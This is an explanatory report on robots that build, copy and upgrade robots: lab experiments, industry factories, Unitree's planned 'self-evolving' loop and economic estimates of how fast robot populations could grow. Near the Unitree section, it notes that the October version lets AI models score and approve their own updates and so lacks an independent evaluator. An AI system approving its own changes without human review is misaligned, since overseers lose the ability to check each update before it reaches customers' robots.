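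Several methods reduce the gap between simulation and reality. A search can vary the friction, weights and delays in the simulator and keep only the bodies that work under all the variations. It can also narrow the choice with a fast, rough simulation, then a more accurate one, and then physical tests. People usually check that a design can be made before building it.

Manufacturing constraints limit which designs are useful. In a simulated grid, an actuator is a square that expands on command, but a real actuator needs power, wiring and space. Bohlinger and Peters' search can adjust motor strength and body mass smoothly, while a builder has to choose from existing motors. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues, bodies that combine several materials, contain embedded sensors or deform a great deal are still difficult to make.

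Smaller upgrades are more realistic. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that much of the practical progress has come from grippers and tools, because redesigning a whole physical robot remains difficult. They also describe a project that successfully tuned the springs on a real four-legged robot after training its controller in simulation. A new finger for the warehouse would be a small upgrade of this kind, because it has few parts, fits the existing arm, and is cheap to test and replace.

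In all of these systems, people choose the task, how designs are scored and the kinds of body the search may consider. None of the systems starts from a need found in a working robot. LACE-CRAFT comes closest, because it uses recordings of a robot's behaviour to propose changes to its body, but the recorded robots are simulated. Wen and colleagues suggest adding video and joint measurements from real robots.

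To close this gap, the warehouse fleet would have to turn its records of dropped bags into a simulated test. The simulated bags would need realistic sizes, weights, stiffness and friction. If they were too stiff, for example, the search might produce a finger that crushed real bags. The score would also have to penalise damage as well as drops, because otherwise a finger that crushed every bag could still score highest.

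## Experiments on robots that build and enlarge robots

A robot fleet with a promising design for a new finger still has to get the finger made. If outside firms make all the parts, the fleet can upgrade only as fast as those firms deliver. Researchers have therefore built machines that assemble other robots, add parts to themselves or build copies of themselves, though people still supply nearly all the working parts.

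### Why a machine can build its equal

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann showed that a machine can build others at least as complex as itself. Machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, as when a lathe makes bolts. If all machines were limited in this way, each generation of robot-built robots would be cruder than the last.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which combines three machines with a blueprint. The constructor, $A$, uses loose parts to build whatever a blueprint describes. The copier, $B$, duplicates any blueprint without interpreting it. The controller, $C$, runs the other two in the right order. The blueprint, $\phi(A+B+C)$, describes all three machines.

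To reproduce the machine, the controller first has the copier duplicate the blueprint. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new $A$, $B$ and $C$. Finally, the controller attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it. The offspring has everything its parent had, so it can repeat the cycle.

Von Neumann's blueprint describes only the machinery, and the copier copies the blueprint for the new machine. This avoids an infinite regress, because a blueprint that described itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on.

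This arrangement also lets offspring inherit changes. Suppose the machine has an extra part, $D$, a gripper with 80 mm fingers. If an accident bends the parent's fingers, its offspring still have straight ones, because the constructor follows the blueprint. But if a copying error changes "80" to "90" in the blueprint, the offspring have 90 mm fingers and pass the new number on. Damage to the descriptions of $A$, $B$ or $C$ can leave the offspring sterile. Changes to the description of $D$ can accumulate, and selection can keep the useful ones, so a machine can have descendants more complex than itself.

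The argument proves that such machines are logically possible, but it does not show where they would get parts or energy, or how fast they would work. Von Neumann imagined his machine floating among "a practically unlimited supply" of parts. Speed can be a serious obstacle even in simulation. In 1995, Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation, a pattern on a grid. It needed 63 billion steps to copy itself, and they had not yet seen it finish.

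### Factories that test what they build

For *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida built the equivalent of von Neumann's constructor, a "mother robot" arm with a gripper and a hot-glue nozzle. It assembled small crawling robots from cubes, some of plain wood and others containing a motor, a battery and a microcontroller.

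Each design was a list of one to five building steps. In a typical step, the arm turned the half-built robot, picked up a cube and glued it on top. The list also set how each motor would swing. The arm then carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds. An evolutionary algorithm used the measured speeds to produce the next generation. Because the arm built and tested every design, the search had no gap between simulated and real performance.

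The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. The average speed of the three fastest robots rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 between the first and last generations. The largest gain was from 2.8 to 6.7 cm per second, on soft foam. About 96% of builds succeeded.

The University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species* describes the process as free of human intervention, but people took the robots apart after each test and cleaned off the glue. In the fifth experiment, they also steadied half-built robots that would have fallen over, and switched off motors that might have hit another cube.

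That experiment showed how strongly a builder limits the designs it can discover. The arm could lift only 550 g, which allowed at most three motorised cubes. In the first four experiments, every half-built robot also had to stand by itself, and one type of body eventually dominated each population. When people steadied the robots, the search was still finding successful new shapes in the last generation, and it reached the highest speed, 7.2 cm per second. This search also started from good earlier designs and used larger mutations, so the human help may not explain the whole difference.

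In a separate calculation that isolates the effect better, Brodbeck and colleagues generated 1.25 million random designs and measured the variety of those the arm could build. Removing the stability requirement raised the effective number of body types from 8.9 to 23.2, and removing all the limits raised it to 35.6.

The children could crawl but could not grip or glue cubes, so none of them could build another robot. The mother did not change. Each child took about ten minutes to design, build and test, and nothing in the process would have shortened that time.

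The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by British and Dutch universities, made some of the parts as well. Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, describe how its factory turns a simulated design into a robot:

1. A 3D printer makes a plastic skeleton.
2. A robot arm inserts a "head" containing the computer and battery, then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton off the printer.
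3. The arm clips on ready-made wheels, joints and sensors, and plugs their cables into the head.

According to the University of York, people still carried the skeleton to the assembly area in an early version of the factory. In the later version, printing a skeleton took just over four hours on average, cooling and removing it took another 25 minutes, and attaching the components took only three to six minutes. The factory could make about ten robots a week, so an experiment with 1,000 robots would take almost two years.

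The researchers had planned to let real and simulated robots "mate", as Robohub reported in *Autonomous robot evolution from cradle to grave*. The experiment they eventually ran alternated between simulation and physical testing. Each round began with ten simulated populations, which produced 500 designs in total. The team built five that combined high scores with unusual bodies. The robots had to explore an arena with 64 floor tiles. Each robot first used the controller from its simulated version, then tried dozens of variations and kept the best one. The team used the most successful robots as the starting designs for the next round of simulation.

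The results were mixed after four rounds, and the total of 20 robots was too small to establish a trend. Performance with the original simulated controllers rose between the first and second rounds, then fell in the third.

The tests showed that the gap between simulated and real performance depends on the robot's body. Six robots with different combinations of wheels and legs each covered 14 to 18 tiles in simulation. In the real arena, wheels often caught on the edges of the tiles, and the legged robots did better on average. But the wheeled robots seemed to improve most when they tried new controllers. In a factory, judging robots as soon as they are built might therefore favour legs, while letting them practise first might favour wheels.

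Some designs that worked in simulation could not work as hardware, often because of problems with electrical power. The voltage lost in a cable equals the current multiplied by the resistance. In a hypothetical leg with two joints in a chain, each joint draws 2 amperes and each cable has a resistance of 0.3 ohms. The first cable carries the current for both joints and loses 1.2 volts, and the second loses another 0.6 volts. The far joint therefore receives only 4.2 volts from a 6-volt battery, and electronics that need 5 volts would reset mid-step. Angus and colleagues added voltage regulators and limited the motors' current, but they still had to exclude some bodies.

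People stocked the factory and watched it work. The arm had no camera, and most assembly failures happened because a person had put a component slightly out of place. Angus and colleagues present the project as a source of lessons and warn that it is not a successful system to copy.

### Robots that enlarge themselves

A robot can also change its body without a factory by attaching parts it finds. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) call this process robot metabolism if the only machines that physically help the robot are made of the same components, and its only supplies are energy and more of those components.

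The robots are built from Truss Links, motorised bars that extend from 28 to 43 cm. The magnets at each link's ends turn freely, so two links can join at many angles. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but three links joined in a triangle can steer.

In the main demonstration, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle absorbed the star. The combined flat shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

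The stick made the robot 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. Each step covered about a quarter less ground than before but took 16 seconds instead of 36. The speed varied widely because the robot tended to turn sideways. The measurements left out stretches in which a robot got stuck or left the course. People had programmed and tuned both ways of walking.

An operator controlled the links in every physical experiment, either by keyboard or by starting prepared movement scripts. Without operator input, the magnets aligned themselves when they came close, and each link would shrink and let go if its battery ran low. Wyder and colleagues used this release mechanism to replace a "dead" walking stick. The robot latched onto a fresh link and dropped the old one, which rolled down the slope. The operator then made the robot topple over twice to get into position and pick up the replacement.

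Folding the flat shape into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. During 37 attempts, the team moved an obstacle, flattened the carpet and learned how to steer. The first success came six attempts after the last adjustment.

To find out whether the links might assemble without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random movements. The flat six-link shape appeared in 44.3% of the runs, partly because the starting positions favoured it, but no run produced a tetrahedron. They argue that longer trials would have produced one, so links could "grow" even by acting randomly. That may be true, but with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably at most about 0.15%, so the average wait would be at least nine days of continuous movement.

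A finished robot can help to build the next one. In a further experiment, a tetrahedron with a walking stick stood above a slot and lifted a triangle and a star from below until they joined into a new tetrahedron. After the team's last change to the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The first robot in a growing collective might therefore make later ones easier to build, but ten attempts are too few to measure how much easier.

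Truss Link robots cannot grow indefinitely because their weight rises in proportion to the number of links, while the strength of their magnetic joints rises more slowly. Two connectors separate under a pull of about 13.7 newtons, roughly the weight of five links. Absorbing another robot also adds nothing to the collective, since one robot gains only what the other loses.

### Robots that assemble copies

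A robot can copy itself without human help if people make the task simple enough. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes an early Lego robot, built by Suthakorn and colleagues, that followed lines on the floor, found four ready-made sections and joined them into a working replica. People had done most of the work in advance, including loading the replica's program.

In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022) asked when a construction robot should stop building and make another robot. Their robots, designed at MIT, move like inchworms over a lattice of open blocks called voxels. The robots are also made of voxels, with motors and electronics added.

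When one robot builds a cube, doubling the cube's width requires eight times as many voxels, and the robot has to carry each one about twice as far, so the job takes 16 times as long. If the number of robots doubles too, the job takes only eight times as long. If the robots also build larger robots that carry whole clusters of voxels, it takes four times as long.

Abdel-Rahman and colleagues wrote a planner that compares starting construction, copying a robot and making a bigger one. For a simulated cone, the best combinations of robots achieved 9 to 80% more output per robot than a single assembler. Larger swarms always finished sooner, but with less output per robot. The planner came close to need detection, because it calculated when the workforce was too small, but people still specified the target shape and the stock of parts.

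In 2022, the MIT group's robots could copy themselves only in simulation, because their magnetic joints were too weak. Neil Gershenfeld, who led the group, said in the MIT News article *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* that they were "almost — but not quite" able to have one robot make another that walked away.

Two years later, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, replaced the magnetic joints with solder that the modules melt themselves. One robot then assembled a second from eight modules. When the second robot grew too tall for the first to reach its top, it bent so that the first could attach the remaining modules. The two then worked together on a small beam. People fed in each module by hand and wired the second robot's power. Each joint took about six minutes to melt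 and cool, so the seven joints between the modules would take about 42 minutes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Budding*, had a parent robot collect loose modules that became a copy of it. They describe the process as

$$R(\mathcal{O}) + \mathcal{E} \longrightarrow R(\mathcal{O} \cup \mathcal{E}) \longrightarrow R(\mathcal{O}) + R(\mathcal{E})$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the parent's original modules, $\mathcal{E}$ is an equal number of loose modules, and $R$ is the robot that a set of modules forms. A five-module "seal" picked up five loose modules one at a time. They folded into a second seal while still attached, and the two robots then pulled apart. A three-module "trilobite" copied itself in the same way.

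An operator steered the parent to every module and judged by eye whether it had attached. The separation followed a human-written program. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each shape. The offspring seal could turn on command, but nobody has tested whether it can produce another seal.

### Closure and the parts that robots cannot make

The experiments automated different stages of the upgrading loop.

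| System | Who detected the need | Who designed the robot | Who assembled it | Where the parts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother robot | People, who chose speed as the goal | An evolutionary algorithm | A robot arm, with some human help in the fifth experiment | Ready-made cubes |
| Autonomous Robot Evolution | People, who chose the exploration task | An evolutionary algorithm | A robot arm, with a person watching | Printed skeletons and ready-made components |
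| Robot Metabolism | People | People | The links, with an operator steering | Ready-made links |
| MIT assemblers, 2024 | People | People | Another robot, with people supplying modules and wiring power | Ready-made modules |
| Robotic Budding | People | People | The parent robot, with an operator steering | Ready-made modules |

No system combined designs that could change with offspring that could build. The mother robot's designs could vary and pass on their changes, but the children they described couldn't build anything. The parent seal might produce offspring that can build, but it has no blueprint that could vary, and its shape depends on the operator's choices and human-written programs.

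The last column of the table shows closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a collective can make. Assembling a robot does not count as making its parts, so the seal has a closure of zero even though it assembled a complete copy of itself. Autonomous Robot Evolution has a higher closure because it prints its robots' skeletons, although its factory still needs a supply of plastic.

Without closure, a population stops growing when its parts run out. Suppose one seal starts with 1,000 loose modules, and every offspring can also reproduce. The population would double seven times, to 128, and then run out of modules during the next round, when it reached 201. After that, it could grow only as fast as people delivered more modules.

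A high closure figure can be misleading, because the parts a fleet still has to buy can limit its growth. Suppose the warehouse fleet could make frames, covers and rubber pads, which account for 90% of a robot's weight. One tonne of bought parts would then be enough for ten tonnes of robots, a great advantage on another planet, where transport is expensive. But every robot would still need a computer. If suppliers delivered 20 computers a month, the fleet could add only 20 robots a month, however much metal it had.

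The parts that robots still cannot make themselves are mostly motors, batteries and computer chips. *Robot Evolution* (2021) notes that no 3D printer could make a working robot complete with a processor, battery, sensors and actuators, but predicts that this problem will be temporary. Such parts require special materials and demanding processes. A typical electric motor needs magnets, tightly wound copper wire and close-fitting bearings. A lithium battery needs purified chemicals and protection from moisture. An advanced chip needs extremely pure silicon and hundreds of production steps in a very clean factory.

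To make its own chips, a collective would also need chip-making machines and spare parts for them. Producing its own raw materials would likewise require machines and spare parts. According to *Self-Concern Across Scales*, existing self-replicating robots still use supplied resources and cannot produce them from scratch. Simpler components would shorten this production chain but would probably perform less well.

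Relying on bought parts limits upgrades as well as growth. A Truss Link must be able to extend by at least 41.5% for a tetrahedron to topple itself and pick up a new link. The best motor that Wyder and colleagues could buy in their chosen range allowed 53%. With a slightly shorter motor, the robot could not have added its walking stick. The warehouse fleet would face the same limit if it could make fingers but not motors, because any finger it designed would have to work with a motor it could buy.

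## What robot factories and deployed fleets show

Robots already help build other robots, and companies shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026. But people still control most of the upgrading loop in industry. Engineers decide what a robot lacks, then design and approve the next version. A few companies want language models to take over the software engineering, but they have published plans and very few results.

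### Factories where robots help to make robots

In the early 1980s, Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, opened a plant near Mount Fuji where robots and machine tools made parts for new robots overnight, with almost nobody present. People assembled the parts during the day. Fanuc later automated much of the assembly too, and its robots could work for weeks with little supervision. Engineers still designed every model, so the plant kept making the same robot until they changed the design.

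*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines in Munich where Agile Robots, a company that grew out of German aerospace research, uses robots to assemble other robots, including its humanoid, Agile ONE. People still do the final assembly and work on the trickiest components, such as the hands. Koetsier doesn't mention the robots finding or correcting design faults.

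Robot hands are hard to assemble because they pack many small parts and cables into little space. At a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, two robot hands tried to assemble a third. According to The Paper's *Embodied AI Still Has Four Unanswered Questions* (2026), they slowly picked up a cable and lined up its connector with a small hole, which was only the first step.

Unitree, the Chinese company behind the G1 humanoid, has put robots in its own factories. China Daily's report on a company talk, *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026), describes their work as "simple testing tasks". Chen Yuelin (2026) published an edited transcript of the talk, *Wang Xingxing's First Public Speech Since the Listing*, whose wording could also mean that Unitree is just trying the robots out there.

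In that talk, Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said that robots can do some simple assembly, but less efficiently than people, and that they need retraining for each new task. Wang blamed the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, when a robot has almost grasped a part but can't correct a small error.

Small errors are a problem in assembly because one robot contains many parts. Suppose assembling a robot takes 50 steps, and a machine completes each step correctly 96% of the time. If the errors are independent and the machine can't repair them, it will build only 13% of robots without a mistake ($0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$). To build 95% of them correctly, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.9% of the time.

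Final assembly can nevertheless be fast. Gordon Cheng, a robotics professor in Munich, once spent five years building a humanoid with a team. In Liu Jia's *Running Is Only the Entry Ticket* (2026), he marvels at a Beijing factory that can finish one in 15 minutes. A single line that finished one robot every 15 minutes, day and night, would produce about 35,000 a year, close to what the whole industry shipped in the first nine months of 2026. So final assembly probably doesn't limit how many humanoids are made. The 15-minute figure excludes the time suppliers spend on motors, chips and batteries, and it doesn't show how much of the assembly is done by robots.

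### Unitree's plan for "self-evolving" robots

Wang proposed automating the design stage in August 2026, the week Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai. By October the project had a name that translates as "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1.0". Xu Zhuoyu and Liu Mingxiang (2026) reported in *Unitree Is Researching a Self-Evolving Physical AI Model* that it was still in preliminary research.

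The August talk set out the intended loop:

1. People supply rules, constraints, tools and their own experience.
2. An AI model searches for research papers and open-source software, then writes code to control a robot.
3. The system trains and tests the code in simulation.
4. A real robot runs the code.
5. AI models and people score the result, and the scores go back to the model that writes the code.

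This closely resembles ENPIRE, the laboratory system in which coding agents rewrote the training code for real robot arms. In August, Wang wanted people to share the last step, scoring the results, because they can easily tell a good result from a bad one, but in October Wang told Xu and Liu that the model would do the scoring itself. The October version therefore lacks the independent evaluator that Zhou and colleagues require.

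In Wang's August account of the plan, people set the rules and help to judge the results. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* exaggerated the plan by describing robots that improve "without any input from human engineers".

In a more modest demonstration, Unitree staff connected a robot to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and gave it written instructions without any task-specific training. The robot painted a picture, changing colours and washing the brush by itself, and in another experiment it placed Go stones accurately on a board. Unitree's Wang Xingxing conceded that precise assembly remains much harder. Entrepreneur magazine's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing: Physical AI Will Break Through in Two or Three Years* (2026), which describes these experiments, adds that Unitree has mainly disclosed an approach. The approach's training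 efficiency, ability to transfer skills and success rate in real settings are unproven.

The painting and the Go game are evidence of ability, but they aren't upgrades, because nothing in the account suggests that they changed the robot lastingly. It presumably would have painted the next picture no better.

Wang gives two main reasons to expect such a loop to speed up. More robots in use would supply more test data, and the loop would improve whenever the underlying language models did. The second reason is plausible, since ASPIRE's scores rose sharply when researchers installed newer models. But that improvement would come from the companies that train the models, with little contribution from Unitree's robots. Robots could therefore improve faster and faster without any recursive self-improvement of their own. Wang's loop also writes only software, so engineers would still design the robots'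 bodies.

EngineAI, another Chinese humanoid maker, is making a similar attempt with a system built on GPT-6 Astra that repeatedly revises a robot's harness. The company's head of robot models told Hu Shujuan that the system scored well in simulation and gave good results on a two-armed robot, but Hu's article, *Robot Companies Race for "Self-Evolution" but Get Stuck on Real Machines* (2026), includes no figures for either. The same engineer said that the cost and risk of real trials and the sim-to-real gap still hold such systems back. The founder of Daxiao Robotics raised the problem of approving updates, since a company that constantly updates its models needs a way to check that each update is safe before it reaches customers' robots.

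The table shows who does what in each case. Where the published accounts mention no role for machines, the entry is an assumption that people do the work.

| Case | Who finds the problem | Who designs the fix | Who builds or installs it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc's plants | People | People | Robots and people | People |
| Agile Robots' factory | People | People | Robots, with people making the hands and finishing the assembly | People |
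| Unitree's plan | AI models and people, when they score tests | AI models, under human rules | AI models, which load code onto robots | AI models and people in the August version, AI models in the October one |
| EngineAI's system | An AI model, mostly in simulation | An AI model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The factories automate hardware production, and the newer systems automate software design. No company has publicly combined the two into a system in which a robot's failures at work lead to a new part that other robots make.

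### How many humanoids companies ship, and for what

Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to East Money's *Global Humanoid Shipments Passed 16,000 in the Third Quarter* (2026). The third-quarter figure is about 45% above the average for the first two quarters. Most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

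Shipment totals for the first half of the year are uncertain, with the highest count more than 50% above the lowest. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. All the firms that give a growth rate agree that shipments rose several-fold in a year.

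Few of these robots went to factories. Entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60%, according to Counterpoint figures in *Global Humanoid Shipments Rose Nearly 300% in the First Half of 2026* (Yang Liang, 2026). Guiding visitors and helping shoppers accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehouse logistics for 5%. If those shares apply to 22,000 robots, about 2,900 went into manufacturing in six months.

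Even those 2,900 are mostly evidence about other industries. Yang's examples are humanoids on production lines for consumer electronics, car parts and batteries. A humanoid that packs car parts earns money that its maker can spend on better robots, but it doesn't make any robots. The shipment counts don't show how many robots work on robot production lines, which is the relevant number for a collective that builds its own members.

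### Tesla's Optimus

Press accounts differ widely on how many Optimus humanoids Tesla makes. In October 2026, TechRadar ran a headline about production rising "to hit 20,000 robots a week". At that rate, Tesla would make more humanoids in a week than Counterpoint counted worldwide in three months.

Tesla was still building its Optimus production lines in mid-2026, according to its own quarterly updates. *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists one line in California and one in Texas, both with the status "Construction" and no installed capacity. The next quarterly update lists them the same way, though by then Tesla's driverless taxi, the Cybercab, had moved from pilot to full production.

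The 20,000 figure probably comes from Tesla's plans. On the call summarised in StatementDog's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), managers gave a target capacity of 1 million Optimus 3 robots a year, or about 19,000 a week. They also planned a plant in Austin for 10 million of the next model, Optimus 4, and warned that volume production would be extremely difficult.

Tesla is spending heavily on AI and Optimus. Its operating income fell 56% in the third quarter as those costs rose, according to *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's production tables don't give a delivery date. A December headline on HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* puts shipping in 2027. That date is consistent with the lines being unfinished in mid-2026, but the headline isn't a statement from Tesla.

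### How well the robots work

Robots have high success rates where companies can prepare the setting. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how the robot would perform over months of ordinary shifts.

Robots succeed less often in unfamiliar settings. When Figure, an American humanoid maker, tried its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to it, the robot succeeded in 56% of trials. According to Wang, this pattern holds across the industry. With enough data and training, many models succeed nearly every time in one fixed setting, but their success rates fall steeply when the objects or the room change. Wang would consider a robot generally useful if it could complete about 80% of spoken or written requests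 in about 80% of unfamiliar places.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This matters for the upgrading loop because the same kind of model can also write a robot's code and diagnose its failures.

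The three percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show which system is best, and they don't measure speed. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid moves components from containers to trolleys, and a BMW logistics manager admitted that such robots are "still slower than humans". Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* also quotes Ben Armstrong of MIT, who argues that simpler machines could do many of these repetitive jobs more cheaply. The same might be true of robot factories, since Fanuc's robots didn't need legs to make other robots. Humanoids are only one route to robots that build robots.

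Reliability over long periods may be a larger obstacle than any single task. Xie Shaofeng, who heads a Chinese government committee on humanoid standards, told Liu Jia that some products manage brief demonstrations but fall short in long-term operation, recovery from faults and maintenance costs. A collective would have to handle all three by itself, or each additional robot would add to the work of the people who maintain them.

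### What outsiders cannot see

Companies rarely publish failed trials or the hours that engineers spent preparing a successful one, so admissions that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Wang had good reason to sound confident the day after Unitree joined the stock market, but said the company had held back from large-scale deployment because its robots weren't efficient or versatile enough.

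Rapid improvement does not show that robots are upgrading themselves. In April 2026, a modified Unitree humanoid reached a peak speed of about 10 metres per second. By August, a new model that the company developed in little more than three months had reached 12.66 metres per second, according to Chen Yuelin's transcript. Unitree's self-evolving system was still in preliminary research at the time, so its engineers and their tools almost certainly produced the improvement. Rising shipments also have an ordinary explanation, since companies can raise money, hire staff and build more production lines.

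No company has shown a working loop, which is some evidence that none has one. Robot makers are competing for investors and customers, and several have publicised systems that barely exist yet, so a company with a loop that clearly worked would have good reason to announce it. This is not proof, because a company could be keeping its methods secret.

Outsiders would need records of who did the work to tell self-upgrading from ordinary engineering. The warehouse fleet's drop rate could fall from 4% to 3% at either level L0 or L1, so outsiders could not determine the level from the drop rate alone.

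DoNews' *The First to Get Embodied RSI Working May Not Have the Strongest Model* (2026) suggests that how long a company takes to turn a problem in the field into a tested improvement is more revealing than its shipments. This time would need to be compared with the number of engineers. If a supplier goes from five useful updates a month to ten by doubling its engineers from 20 to 40, each engineer produces as much as before. If the same 20 engineers produce ten updates, automation may be helping, although it could be an office coding assistant unrelated to the robots. The clearest sign of self-upgrading would be a steady flow of useful updates while the engineers' hours fell towards zero, but no robot maker has published figures showing this.

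## Economic estimates of how fast robots could multiply

Robots could multiply quickly even if their designs never improved. Most estimates of how quickly assume that production methods stay as they are.

The estimates assume that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and control machines about as well as people control their own bodies. No present system can do this. With such AI, factories could make robot workers as well as machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the supply of workers has always been the critical constraint on production. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, which Binder attributes to a lack of workers to run extra factories.

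Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks that AI able to do every remote job could also run robots. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These examples show that well-controlled machines can do skilled work, but not that they can do it as fast or as cheaply as people.

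### Forethought's estimates from factories and wages

The simplest estimate comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call a rough research note. They asked how long factories would take to produce equipment worth as much as the factories themselves. US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so the answer is about 2.1 years.

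The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the error doesn't affect their ratio. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a technical series behind the article, uses government data that put all private plant and equipment in the US at about 27 trillion dollars.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjusted the figure for automated factories. The ratio ignores the cost of labour, but they expect round-the-clock operation to make up for that. They also suggest that control by very capable AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less.

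That last adjustment may be too generous. Binder cites data showing that the best plants in a typical manufacturing industry get about 50% more output than average from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management.

The ratio is also crude in other ways. New equipment can start making more equipment before the 2.1 years are up, and continuous reinvestment would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years. But some equipment wears out and needs replacing, and factories can't expand without more steel and electricity from other industries, which need new equipment too.

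Davidson and Hadshar also calculated how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

A population of robots would take longer than that to double, because it would also need new factories. A robot's maker might set its price by spreading the cost of the factory over ten years. If the population doubles every two years, the maker has to recover that cost in two, which makes the factory's share of each robot's cost five times as high. Each robot would earn 480,000 dollars in that time, nearly five times its price, so a two-year doubling looks affordable. Replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI might shorten the doubling time to about a year.

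Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the factory ratio. They end their appendix by describing the likely initial doubling time as "a few years", so their headline figure of about one year is a rough estimate.

### How experience curves shorten the doubling time

If the robots and the way of making them stay the same, the doubling time stays the same too, as long as materials last. For growth to accelerate, robots must become easier to make. Forethought estimates this effect from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it people have made. If the cost halves every $d$ doublings of production, then after $n$ doublings it is

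$$c_n = c_0 \cdot 2^{-n/d}$$

where $c_0$ is the starting cost. When robots and their factories cost half as much, the same effort builds twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

The value of $d$ varies widely between industries. In the studies that Forethought collected, it ranges from 1 to 10 for chemicals and from 1 to 2.5 for hardware, and it is about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are a well-known exception, with a value of 0.2. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a value of 1 for robots but doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

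If a robot population first doubles in one year, and its doubling time halves after every three doublings, it grows 512-fold in 5.25 years. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, and the last three take 0.75 years.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost with each doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 21% | 5.25 years |
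| 5 | 13% | 7.0 years |
| Cost never falls | 0% | 9.0 years |

The pattern can't continue forever, because with $d = 3$ it would imply an infinite number of robots after six years. Forethought uses biology to estimate a maximum speed, noting that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It also estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, if each used as much energy as a human body. Starting from 100,000 robots, the population would need about 30 doublings to reach that limit, so the curve would have many doublings in which to take effect.

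One curve may not describe all 30 doublings. Manufacturers have made few humanoids, so doubling the total is easy at first and may well bring large savings. But manufacturers already make steel, motors and chips in enormous quantities. A hundred times as many humanoids would add little to the world's experience of making steel, so the price of steel would barely change. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of equipment with a worse curve could hold back the rest.

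Experience curves also include the effects of upgrading, since costs fell in the past partly because people redesigned products and factories. Whether robots could cut costs as quickly depends on how fast further improvements become harder to find and how long they take to test.

### How an input-output table gives a maximum growth rate

Binder's estimate covers the suppliers that the factory ratio leaves out. It uses an input-output table, a record of what each industry buys from the others. The US government's 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and Binder's technical series uses 398 of them. Other government data show how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out.

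A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how such a table can be used to calculate a maximum growth rate. Machine factories need $60 of equipment to make $100 of machinery a year, and steelworks need $160 of equipment to make $100 of steel a year. Each $100 of machinery contains $50 of steel.

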